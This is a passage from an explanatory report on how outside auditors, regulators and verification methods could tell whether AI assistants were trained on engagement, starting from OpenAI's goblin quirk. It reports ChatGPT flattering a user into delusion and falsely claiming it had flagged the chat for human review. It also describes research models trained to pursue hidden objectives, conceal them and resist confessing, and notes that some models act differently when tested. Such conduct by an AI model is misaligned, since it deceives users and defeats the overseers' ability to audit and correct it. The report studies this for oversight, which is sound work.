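This didn't explain why the model also mentioned goblins to people who had never chosen the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but staff found that, during training, the habit grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from responses with the prompt to responses without it.

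Later fine-tuning on the model's own outputs could reinforce the behaviour. Staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured the creatures, and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause. It mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had, even though OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI instructed Codex not to mention the creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

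Many outsiders learned of the problem from that instruction. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the instruction appeared in a document OpenAI posted on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, as part of the open-source release of Codex's command-line program. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, people spotted it after OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's explanation followed.

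An outsider could have taken some of the steps in the investigation, but not the ones that identified the reward.

| Step | Could an outsider have done it? |
|---|---|
| Notice the odd words and count them across versions | Yes, with saved answers or access to both versions |
| Compare the Nerdy personality with the others | Yes, by changing the setting and repeating the same prompts |
| Measure each personality's share of all goblin mentions | No, this requires OpenAI's usage data |
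| Test GPT-5.5 in Codex without the ban on creatures | Yes, OpenAI published a command for removing it |
| Check which reward favoured the creatures | No, this requires the rewards and the outputs from training |
| Track the habit during training | No, this requires outputs from unfinished versions |
| Search the fine-tuning data | No |

Someone who had taken all the available steps would probably have blamed the Nerdy system prompt, which was only part of the explanation. The inversion formula could also have misled them. Goblins became 2.75 times as common (a rise of 175%), and the logarithm of 2.75 is about 1.0, so the formula implies that a goblin added about $1.0\,\beta$ to an answer's reward. But OpenAI had given no such reward under the default personality.

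OpenAI attributes the goblins to a reward for the Nerdy personality, but an outsider might also have guessed that users enjoyed the goblins and that OpenAI had trained on users' reactions. Even after this unusually open account, the public knows what the reward favoured but not whether its scores came from human graders, another model or users.

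## What outside auditors can test with each kind of access

OpenAI traced its goblins using rewards, training outputs and usage data that no outsider had. Most outside auditors start with black-box access, which only lets them send prompts and read answers. White-box access also lets them inspect a model's weights and internal activity. Some auditors may also get chat logs from users, older versions of the assistant, the training data or the company's A/B test results.

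### Prompts and answers

According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an auditor needs at least black-box access to conduct an informative audit. This access provides concrete evidence about the particular system and lets the auditor query it repeatedly with ease.

Measuring a habit this way is cheap. Suppose an auditor wants to tell an assistant that ends 60% of its answers with an offer from one that does so 50% of the time. The rule of thumb for A/B tests gives the number of prompts to send to each assistant:

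$$n\approx\frac{16\times 0.55\times 0.45}{0.10^{2}}\approx 400$$

A script can send 800 prompts in an afternoon. The 400 prompts should all be different, because a prompt that draws an offer once will usually draw one again. Ten answers to each of 40 prompts would therefore provide less information.

More prompts wouldn't explain the habit, which could still come from return visits, graders' tastes or a line in the system prompt.

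Rare behaviours take many tests just to find. Suppose an assistant misbehaves only with 2% of users, whom it recognises from what they write. An auditor who generates random user profiles that match the real population needs 149 of them for a 95% chance of including at least one such user ($0.98^{149}\approx 0.05$). If the assistant misbehaves with those users only one time in ten, a single conversation per profile has a 0.2% chance of revealing it, and the auditor needs about 1,500 profiles for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

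Seeing one bad answer is weak evidence that the assistant treats vulnerable users differently if other users sometimes get bad answers too. If everyone else gets them 1% of the time, 1,500 conversations will produce about 18, compared with 15 if vulnerable users got them at the same rate, and that difference could easily be chance. An auditor who guesses the right cue needs far fewer conversations. If the vulnerable users are those who mention living alone, 100 profiles that mention it would get about 10 bad answers, compared with about one for 100 profiles that don't.

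Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it, so a clean result from obviously artificial prompts deserves less trust.

### What short scripts miss

A typical scripted test sends one message from an empty account. An assistant with memory may behave differently after a month of conversations about the user's divorce. To test that, an auditor has to keep accounts going for weeks. Every message also changes what the assistant remembers, so it is difficult to repeat a test exactly.

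Conversation length matters even when an assistant has no memory of past conversations. OpenAI says its safeguards are less effective in longer conversations, according to the TechCrunch article *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025).

The public app and the interface that developers use can also give different answers. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his weblog that ChatGPT ran a custom version of GPT-4o in 2025, so an auditor who tested GPT-4o through the developer interface may have examined a different model from the one most people used. An auditor who tests the app instead may not know which model answered, because GPT-5 came with a router that sends sensitive questions to safer models. Two accounts may get different versions on the same day if the company has put them in different groups of an A/B test.

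### Donated transcripts

Users' own chat logs avoid most of these problems because they come from the real product and include long conversations. One outside audit used a single user's logs. In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian, spent three weeks talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a form of mathematics that could take down the internet. With Brooks's permission, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the full transcript of more than a million words and published the results in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025).

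Adler also checked what ChatGPT told Brooks about itself. When Brooks realised the discovery was false and wanted to report the incident, ChatGPT said it had marked the conversation for human review as a "high-severity incident". OpenAI confirmed to Adler by email that ChatGPT can't do this.

Adler also analyzed some of the conversations with classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had developed to study users' emotional well-being and published in March 2025. According to Zeff, in a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages for "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% for affirming that he was unique.

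The transcript is strong evidence that ChatGPT behaved this way with a real user, over a longer period than any one-message test would have covered. It provides little evidence of how common the behaviour was, since Adler chose the case because it had gone badly. It is also hard to know how unusual 85% is without figures from the same classifiers on ordinary conversations.

OpenAI had already begun withdrawing the April update, which added a reward for thumbs-up clicks, so that reward probably doesn't explain the agreement in May. But the version it restored was also flattering, and OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between answers.

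Fortune reports that Google's Gemini helped Brooks break free. An auditor could build a test from this by giving several assistants the same partial transcript and comparing what each writes next. If only ChatGPT kept agreeing, the length of the conversation couldn't be the whole explanation. The auditor would have to try several starting points, including early ones, because a model given 500 flattering replies as its own earlier turns may simply continue in the same style.

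*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studies a larger collection of logs, with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The median conversation has 14 messages and the mean is about 82, so a minority of very long conversations contain much of the text.

The researchers had a Gemini model check each message for the relevant items on a list of 28 features, such as a chatbot's claim to be sentient. In a sample of 560 labels, the model's label matched the majority of three human raters 77.9% of the time. The model found signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages.

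The researchers then tested which kinds of messages were followed by more conversation, adjusting for how far into the conversation each message appeared. After a message expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, it was more than 50% longer.

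These are correlations, and an infatuated user may both declare love and keep writing. Still, a reward model trained on such logs to predict further messages might score a chatbot's declarations of love highly, whether or not they caused anyone to write more. The correlations don't show that any company trained a model this way. The 19 users also aren't typical, since many came from a support group and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion.

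A panel of ordinary users, recruited whether or not they had been harmed, would be much more useful. Auditors could learn from its logs which reply endings lead people to write again, and so which quirks a model would probably learn if it were rewarded for getting another message. About 50 examples of each kind of ending are enough to detect a hook that raises the chance of another message after a goodbye from 5% to 25%. Detecting small effects on whether users return the next day would take tens of thousands of users.

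### Successive versions

An auditor who saves answers from every version of an assistant can date sudden changes in its behaviour and detect slow drift. Suppose three updates each raise the share of answers that end with an offer by 4 percentage points, from 50% to 62%. Detecting any one of these steps takes about 2,500 prompts per version, but detecting the difference between the first version and the last takes about 275 per version. An auditor who compares each release only with the one before might miss the whole change.

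Counting closing offers misses any change that auditors didn't think to count. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compares ways of finding unexpected differences between two models. One has a language model describe the differences in plain words. Another uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into interpretable features. The language model's descriptions were about as good by the paper's measures, and usually identified more abstract differences. An outsider with only saved answers may therefore be at little disadvantage in finding out what changed.

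Such a search will also produce false alarms. If it turns up 40 differences and none is real, about two will pass a 5% significance test by chance. The auditor should therefore confirm each difference on new prompts.

### Games with planted behaviours

Researchers test auditing methods by training a model to have a hidden behaviour and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal that objective. Three of four teams discovered it, according to the review of earlier work in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *AuditBench* also reports that black-box access was not enough in another such test, where the models were hiding their abilities.

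Few human teams are available, and a team that has seen the answer can't repeat the same audit. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, with four models for each behaviour. They trained half the models on example conversations and half on invented documents that described the behaviour. They then trained all 56 models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

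The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat, including system prompts | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a change to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words the tool had chosen | 51.6% |
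| Chat, plus many user messages written by the model itself | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many continuations of plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |

The researchers call the last three black-box tools because they don't access the model's internals. But they require control over the input format, which an ordinary chat app doesn't give its users. The first row is the relevant one for someone who can only send prompts and read answers.

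White-box tools helped with some models and hurt with others. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the agent did nearly 4 points worse with the tools than with chat alone. Some tools distracted the agent. For example, models adjusted to be honest often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

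Several of the planted behaviours resemble those people associate with engagement training. One set of models always flattered the user, and another tried to make the user emotionally attached. The agent reliably found both through ordinary chat, because the models showed them in normal answers. Deference to users who were wrong was harder to find. The agent identified it in 17 of 64 runs with chat alone, compared with 41 when it could also read summaries of longer test conversations from an automated tool called Petri.

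The model most like an assistant that targets a small group gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. When a tool had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the agent found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with weaker training against confession. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the cue it needed.

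These results are encouraging for measuring behaviour, but finding a planted behaviour is easier than identifying the reward used to train a commercial assistant. The agent succeeded if it named the behaviour, whereas users of a commercial assistant have often done that already, and auditors need to find out what caused it. The agent also knew there was something to find, and the researchers could check its guesses against the truth.

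None of the 56 models learned its planted behaviour from users' reactions. The four that sought emotional attachment learned this from conversations or documents that other AI models wrote. An auditor who discovered the behaviour and blamed engagement training would have been wrong about the cause in every case.

### Looking inside the model

White-box access becomes more useful if the auditor also has the model as it was before training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, fed the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text to a model before and after fine-tuning. They recorded the internal activity $h$ in the middle layer, a list of numbers for each token, and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

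$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000}\Big(h^{\text{after}}_{j}(t_i)-h^{\text{before}}_{j}(t_i)\Big)$$

Here $t_i$ is a piece of text and $j$ is the token's position. The researchers found the words that the average difference most resembled. They also added an amplified copy of the difference to the model's activity to see what the model would write. When they asked a model they had trained on false facts about baking for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a method for baking cakes.

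An AI agent that had these results and could send five prompts to both models identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 30 of 33 models, or 91%. The best agent without the results identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

The method is much less promising for a commercial assistant. The researchers found that broad fine-tuning of the kind used to make chat assistants left minimal traces or none. Even in the narrowly trained models, mixing an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data hid most of the traces. Reinforcement learning on engagement would be one part of a long and varied training process, so its traces would probably be faint.

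*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train models to explain in plain language how fine-tuning has changed them. The method worked in two small demonstrations, one involving hidden behaviours. It required many examples of changed weights with known descriptions, so an auditor who wanted a model to report engagement training would presumably need many models trained on known rewards, some based on engagement and some not. The auditor would also have to check that the method wasn't just recognising warmth or offers at the end of replies.

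*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than prompts and answers. An auditor who has the model's weights can search systematically for inputs that trigger a behaviour, examine the model's internal activity, or fine-tune the model to see which behaviours return easily. Searching for inputs could help most with the assistant that misbehaves with 2% of users, where it is hard to guess which cue triggers the behaviour.

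In *AuditBench*, the best white-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones, which is some evidence against expecting too much from white-box tools. But Sheshadri and colleagues tested a small agent with one set of tools, and found that it often had useful evidence and failed to interpret it. Better auditors might benefit more from white-box tools. Even a perfect reading of the weights might not show where the rewards came from, because rewards from different sources can produce the same weights.

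### Training data and the company's own tests

An auditor who has the reference model can estimate what the reward favoured by comparing the assistant's answers before and after training. With the reward model, they can test this directly by scoring two goodbyes that are identical except that one ends with a hook to keep the user talking. If the one with the hook scores higher, the reward model favoured the hook, but it might have learned that preference from human raters' scores rather than from engagement data.

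An auditor with access to the reward model's training data could determine whether it was trained on return visits. Suppose each logged answer is labeled 1 or 0 in a column with an uninformative name such as "score_b". The auditor can compare these labels with the server's record of which users came back within a week. If 40% of users returned and 40% of labels are 1, unrelated labels would match the record about 52% of the time by chance. If the labels match every time, they almost certainly represent return visits, whatever the company calls them. This test works only if the data are complete and genuine, which the auditor would have to confirm from company records.

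In the strongest test, the company would retrain the assistant twice from the same reference model, once with the suspected engagement signal and once without it, keeping everything else the same. Any difference larger than the ordinary variation between training runs would be due to the signal. The comparison would also show how much harm the signal had done.

An auditor could use a company's A/B test results to find out whether it chose among finished models by return rate, which the training data would not show. The auditor would need the results for every candidate, including the ones the company rejected. Only cases in which return rate and quality scores favoured different candidates are useful, because a candidate that was best on both would have been chosen by either standard. If there were six such cases and the company chose the candidate with the higher return rate every time,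 the probability of that happening by coin flips would be 1 in 64. The auditor would still have to check for other reasons for the choices, such as cost or speed.

Figures that a company chooses to publish are a poor substitute for access. Adler, quoted on Santa Clara University's website, has warned that companies are more inclined to release analyses that reflect well on them. After OpenAI published estimates of how many users showed signs of distress, a Georgetown Law commentary objected that the company hadn't described its method in detail. OpenAI itself had warned that later figures might not be comparable. An auditor could not use such figures to tell whether a new version was better or worse than the last.

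### An audit that outsiders could run

A university or consumer group could run a useful audit without the company's help. It would need accounts with several assistants, a panel of users willing to share their chats, and a few months. No published audit has combined these parts.

The auditor would begin with 1,200 prompts for a general assistant with no persona. After the answer, 400 would leave the user with a useful next step and 400 would not. In the other 400, the user would say goodbye. The auditor would send all the prompts to every new version through both the app and the developer interface, and to other companies' assistants for comparison. Graders who didn't know which assistant had written each answer would flag hooks and missing information.

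To test memory, the auditor would keep 80 accounts active for a month. Half would mention loneliness, and the other half would share equally personal details that don't involve loneliness. If hooks appeared in 45% of goodbyes to one group and 15% to the other, 40 accounts per group would be about enough to detect the difference. Detecting a smaller difference would take more accounts.

The panel would help the auditor distinguish training on engagement from training on other signals, such as ratings. Its logs would show which endings lead people to write again. The auditor would then show pairs of endings to graders and other users and ask which they preferred. The most informative endings are those that keep people writing even though both graders and users dislike them, because ordinary ratings give a company no reason to favour them. Before the next release, the auditor would publish a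 prediction of which endings would become more common if the company was training on engagement.

| Result | Reasonable conclusion | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hooks increase at goodbyes in the app but not through the developer interface | The app's system prompt, memory or choice of model matters | Whether the app uses a model with different training |
| Hooks increase at goodbyes through both routes | The model probably has a habit of prolonging conversations | Engagement training, fiction or imitation of another model |
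| Disliked endings increase in the new version, as predicted | Engagement data probably influenced the model | Whether it was a reward, a way of choosing among versions, or inherited from an older model |
| No increase in any test | Any effect is smaller than the tests could detect | Weak, rare or slow effects |

Nobody has measured how often the third result would occur without engagement training. Suppose an auditor starts with a 30% belief that the company used engagement data in training, and the prediction would come true for 60% of assistants trained that way and 10% of the others. The auditor's belief would rise to 72% if the prediction came true and fall to 16% if it didn't. A 72% belief justifies asking the company specific questions, but not announcing that it rewarded its model for retention.

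A negative result can set an upper limit on how often a behaviour occurs. If 1,500 varied profiles produce no case of pressure to stay, the auditor can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 0.2% of such conversations. An assistant that pressed 2% of users to stay, in one of every ten conversations with them, would be at that limit. The assistant could also still have been trained with a small weight on engagement or a reward for return visits, since neither has to produce pressure to stay.

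## Records, legal duties and technical proofs of how a model was trained

An auditor whose tests suggest that an assistant was trained on engagement still needs the company's records to know whether it was. One authentic document can confirm it, but ruling it out requires a complete account of every reward, dataset and choice between candidate models used to produce the released assistant.

### Why confirming is easier than ruling out

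Suppose someone obtains the reward settings for a released model, and they include a weight of 0.1 on "predicted return within seven days". If the file is authentic and the company used it to train that model, the company trained on engagement, whatever its other records contain. A memo proposing a retention reward, or the settings of an abandoned trial, would show only that someone had considered it, because companies run many experiments that they never release.

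Suppose an honest company wants to prove that it never used engagement data to train or select its models. It used 12 reward signals and 40 datasets, and chose between candidate models 38 times. An auditor checks all 90 items and is 99% sure that each one was free of engagement data. If the errors are independent, the auditor can be only about 40% sure that all 90 were ($0.99^{90}\approx 0.40$). The auditor also has to establish that the list is complete, which takes evidence from outside it, such as interviews with staff or computing bills that match the declared training runs.

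A narrower denial is easier to check. For example, a company could state that no reward in its last round of reinforcement learning depended on anything users did after receiving an answer. An auditor could test that claim with the reward settings for that round and the training data of the reward models listed in those settings.

### The records that would settle each route

The five routes by which engagement data can shape a model leave different records.

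| Route | Records that would settle it | How it could escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement as the reward | Reward definitions and weights for every round of training, with their history | A signal has an uninformative name |
| Predicted engagement as the reward | The labels used to train each reward model, and the code that produced them | The company bought the reward model or reused an old one |
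| Approval signals chosen because they raise usage | Reports and messages from when the company chose or reweighted the signals | Staff made the decision in a conversation |
| Choosing among finished models | Launch criteria, A/B dashboards for every candidate, and the message approving the release | Managers applied a criterion that nobody wrote down |
| Inheritance from an older model | The origin of all fine-tuning data, and the same records for each model that wrote any of it | The older model belongs to another company |

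A thumbs-up reward looks the same in the code whether the company chose it because it tracks quality or because it raises daily use. An auditor examining approval signals therefore needs to know the company's reasons as well as the reward settings.

Inheritance can make the search very long. If three older models supplied fine-tuning examples for the assistant, and each of those had learned from three others, and so on, going back three generations would mean checking 39 models (3 + 9 + 27).

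### Who could obtain them

Some laws and pledges could give outsiders access to these records. Others restrict how a chatbot behaves without reaching its training at all.

| Instrument | Position in December 2026 | Does it concern engagement? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | The Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 | Only through a general duty to document training |
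| US Federal Trade Commission orders | Issued to seven companies in September 2025 | Yes, including plans to lengthen chats |
| California's companion-chatbot law | In force, with annual reports from July 2027 | Barely, through break reminders for minors |
| Washington's and Oregon's laws | Both start on 1 January 2027 | Yes, through limits on manipulative engagement techniques |
| China's rules on human-like services | In force since 15 July 2026 | Yes, through bans on encouraging dependence |
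| Court discovery | Available in a lawsuit | If the claims in the lawsuit do |
| Whistleblower laws | In force in California and the EU | Only if the conduct breaks a law |
| Embedded evaluators | Pledged in September 2026 | Not specifically |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which include the models behind the leading assistants. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For models on the market before then, such as GPT-4o, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

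Article 53, reproduced by Better Regulation, requires a provider to keep technical documentation of the model, "including its training and testing process". The provider must give this documentation on request to national authorities and to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents, which include the training methods, the key design choices, the type and origin of the data, and "what the model is designed to optimise for".

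That last phrase is broad enough to cover a reward for return visits. But a provider could answer it with a sentence about helpfulness, since the annex doesn't expressly require a list of reward signals or their weights. It also doesn't require the provider to explain how it chose between finished versions.

Under Article 91, the Commission may request "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" (SpringLex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024). DATUREX's copy of the article (2024) refers to fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

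If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the office to appoint independent experts and request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets programs send requests to a model, so evaluators could be limited to black-box access or get much deeper access. Because the article refers to access to the model, a company might argue that it doesn't cover training code or A/B testing dashboards.

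The AI Office can evaluate a model on one of two grounds: to check compliance with the Act or to investigate systemic risks. Rewarding a model for return visits doesn't in itself breach the documentation duty in Article 53, but leaving it out of the documentation may, which would give the AI Office the first ground. The second ground is harder to use, although the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. In either case, the documents go to the authorities and not to the public.

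### Federal orders and state laws in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has asked more direct questions about engagement. In September 2025, it sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not to Anthropic, according to its announcement. The orders concern "AI companions", but the definition easily covers general assistants because it includes any generative AI program that can simulate human-like communication by offering, for example, professional advice or entertainment.

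The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) requires each company to describe how it planned "to materially increase the frequency or duration of User chat sessions". It also covers features that were designed to have this effect, had it, or were likely to have it, so a company can't leave out a feature just because it had another purpose. Other items cover any link the company has drawn between engagement and revenue, and how it trained and fine-tuned its models.

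The most useful item may be the one requiring companies to document all research into effects on the frequency or duration of chats or on overall engagement. The definition of research includes A/B tests, so the requirement should cover tests comparing candidate models by how often users returned. For each study, the company must give the findings and any actions recommended based on them.

The FTC issued the order under a power meant for wide-ranging studies with no specific law enforcement purpose. The order doesn't explicitly require companies to disclose reward weights, and it often requires only "Documents sufficient to show" something, so each company can choose which documents to submit. An official has to swear to the report, which was due within 45 days, so a misleading answer is riskier than a vague blog post. But the FTC will publish confidential commercial information only in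 aggregate or anonymous form. The public might learn, for example, that two of the seven companies used return visits in training, but not which two.

California came close to regulating engagement in its companion-chatbot law, SB 243. The July 2025 draft, analysed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025), would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a companion chatbot from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", and to submit to regular independent audits. It would also have restricted "rewards", meaning those the chatbot gives users at unpredictable intervals, not the scores used in training.

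The law that the governor signed in October, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), omits both the engagement clause and the audits. It requires operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine if users might reasonably think otherwise, and to have a protocol for conversations about suicide. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. The annual reports will cover only crisis referrals and suicide protocols. In The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*, James Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, called the law "heavily watered down" after industry pressure.

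Washington and Oregon went further by restricting manipulative engagement techniques, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). The Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225*, in a version from before the bill was signed, defines these as techniques that cause the chatbot "to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship" with a minor. Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots* (2026) gives examples from the law, including excessive praise and prompting a minor to return for emotional support. Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives the date both laws take effect.

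These rules govern how a chatbot behaves rather than how it was trained. A company could break Washington's law through a system prompt alone, or comply with it while rewarding its model in training for bringing adults back. The law also exempts general virtual assistants and some business tools, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026), so it may not cover every product that minors use for companionship.

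### China's rules on human-like services

China's measures come closest to regulating what a company is trying to achieve. Article 10 prohibits providers from making it a service goal to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or lead them into addiction or dependence, according to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa. Under this article, a company would find it hard to defend rewarding a model for hours of conversation, but if it rewarded return visits, it could argue that its goal was user satisfaction and that the visits were only a way to measure it.

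Article 8 deals with conduct, but its translations differ on whether a provider breaks it by doing any one of three things or only by doing all three. The English version in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) forbids providers to "excessively cater to users, induce emotional dependency or addiction, or undermine" their real relationships, so any one is enough. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) joins the three with "and", and the Japanese version treats them as a chain in which flattery induces dependence and damages relationships. On either of these readings, a flattering assistant whose users keep their friends may be within the rules.

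Article 19 requires the provider to stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave, and forbids it from obstructing the user by continuing the interaction. This directly bans a practice that researchers found on companion apps, where the chatbot's replies to a goodbye were meant to keep the user talking.

Providers must also send safety assessments to the provincial authorities before launch, and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessments cover how the provider processed its training data and how long people use the service, but the measures don't require a list of the rewards used in training. Another rule bars providers from training on sensitive personal information in users' chats without separate consent. A log of the days each user returned might fall outside that rule.

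The measures are limited in scope and penalties. As Just Security points out, the design requirements protect users of all ages, but the measures exempt work assistants, question-answering tools and similar services that don't involve sustained emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins thinks they probably don't apply to providers outside China. The maximum fine is about US$15,000 in serious cases and US$30,000 where someone's life or health has been harmed, though the authorities can also order a provider to stop the service.

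### Courts, whistleblowers and embedded evaluators

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. In federal courts, the documents must be relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case. A plaintiff who alleges that a company designed its chatbot to create dependence can therefore ask for reward settings, launch decisions and staff messages about them. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, made such an allegation against OpenAI in August 2025.

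Discovery can show why a company made a decision, which most of the other instruments cannot, and lawyers can question staff under oath. It can also produce large amounts of data. In the New York Times' copyright lawsuit, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chat logs with identifying details removed. But a copyright plaintiff has no reason to ask about return visits. Courts often keep commercial secrets under seal, and many cases settle before the public sees anything.

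Employees can also reveal what a company leaves out of its own account. OpenAI publicly explained why it released its flattering update, but it was employees who told the New York Times that users came back more often to the chosen version. Legal protection for whistleblowers is patchy. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. An engagement reward doesn't fit that description. California's general labour law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities, and an EU directive does the same for breaches of the AI Act. Those laws could apply if a company publicly denied using return visits in training and an employee knew the denial was false, because deceiving consumers is illegal even where training on return visits is legal.

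The newest idea is to put evaluators inside the companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), and Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). Amodei's essay is about slowing the development of the most capable AI. Given that purpose, the evaluators will probably spend their time on dangerous capabilities and loss of control. An evaluator with access to a company's training systems could still look up a reward definition in minutes, if the terms of access allowed it and the evaluator was free to report the answer.

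### Proving how a model was trained

All these instruments depend on the company handing over genuine records. Researchers have been working on a way to check records against the model itself. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call this a proof of training data: a procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier that particular data produced a particular set of weights. Applied to an assistant, it would work roughly like this:

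1. Before training, the developer fixes the data, their order, the code and the random seed (the number that determines every "random" choice in the run). It computes a hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character, and gives the hashes to the verifier. The data stay private, but the developer can't change them later without detection.
2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at regular intervals, and hands over their hashes too.
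3. After training, the verifier picks some segments at random. For each one, the developer reveals the two checkpoints and the data used between them.
4. The verifier starts from the first checkpoint, repeats the training on those data, and checks that the result matches the second.

If a training run has 1,000 segments and the developer falsified 10 of them, a verifier who re-runs 100 segments chosen at random has about a 65% chance of including at least one falsified segment. Re-running 300 raises that chance to about 97%, but takes 30% of the computation used in the original run.

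Choi and colleagues also found a check that takes far less computation than repeating the training. A model temporarily overfits to examples it has just seen, so it predicts them slightly better than similar examples it hasn't seen recently. The verifier can test whether a checkpoint shows this advantage on the data the developer claims to have just used. If it doesn't, the developer probably used something else.

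Repeating a training run exactly is difficult because different chips round numbers slightly differently, and the differences build up. A verifier who tolerates these differences may also miss some cheating. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) have the developer train at higher precision and record how it rounded borderline values, so that the verifier can round them the same way. They reproduced training exactly on different types of chip, for models of up to about 117 million parameters.

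Another approach would let the developer keep its data secret even from the verifier. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to prove mathematically that each training step followed the rules. For an image model with 10 million parameters, the proof took about 15 minutes per step. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take about 104 days, and leading assistants are many thousands of times larger than that model.

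In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, so the verifier also has to repeat the sampling and scoring of answers, using the same reward model. This takes more computation, but the proof then covers the reward, which an auditor of engagement training needs.

### What a perfect proof would leave out

Even if all of this worked at full scale, it would show only that certain files and certain code produced certain weights.

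A proof of training wouldn't show what a label means. If a reward model learned from a file of scores between 0 and 1, the proof would confirm that the developer used this file, but not whether the scores came from graders or from server logs, because they were produced before training began. The developer could extend the proof backwards by committing to its server logs as it records them and to the code that turns them into labels. Even then, a product team could find that closing questions bring users back, and write into the graders' instructions that good answers end with a question. The scores would still come from graders, but engagement data would have determined what the graders rewarded.

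A proof also covers only the runs that the developer declares. The developer could train a second, undeclared model on return visits, have it write 100,000 example answers, and list them in the declared run as "synthetic data". *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips keep records of the weights they are training, so that inspectors could find undeclared runs. It targets very large runs. A round of post-training can use a small fraction of the computing power and would be much easier to hide.

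Finally, a proof of training cannot show why a company chose one finished model over another. Suppose a company trains ten candidates, proves for each that its rewards contained no engagement data, and releases the one whose users return most often. Every proof would be valid, but the reason for the choice would be found only in the launch criteria, the dashboard and the memories of the people who made the decision.

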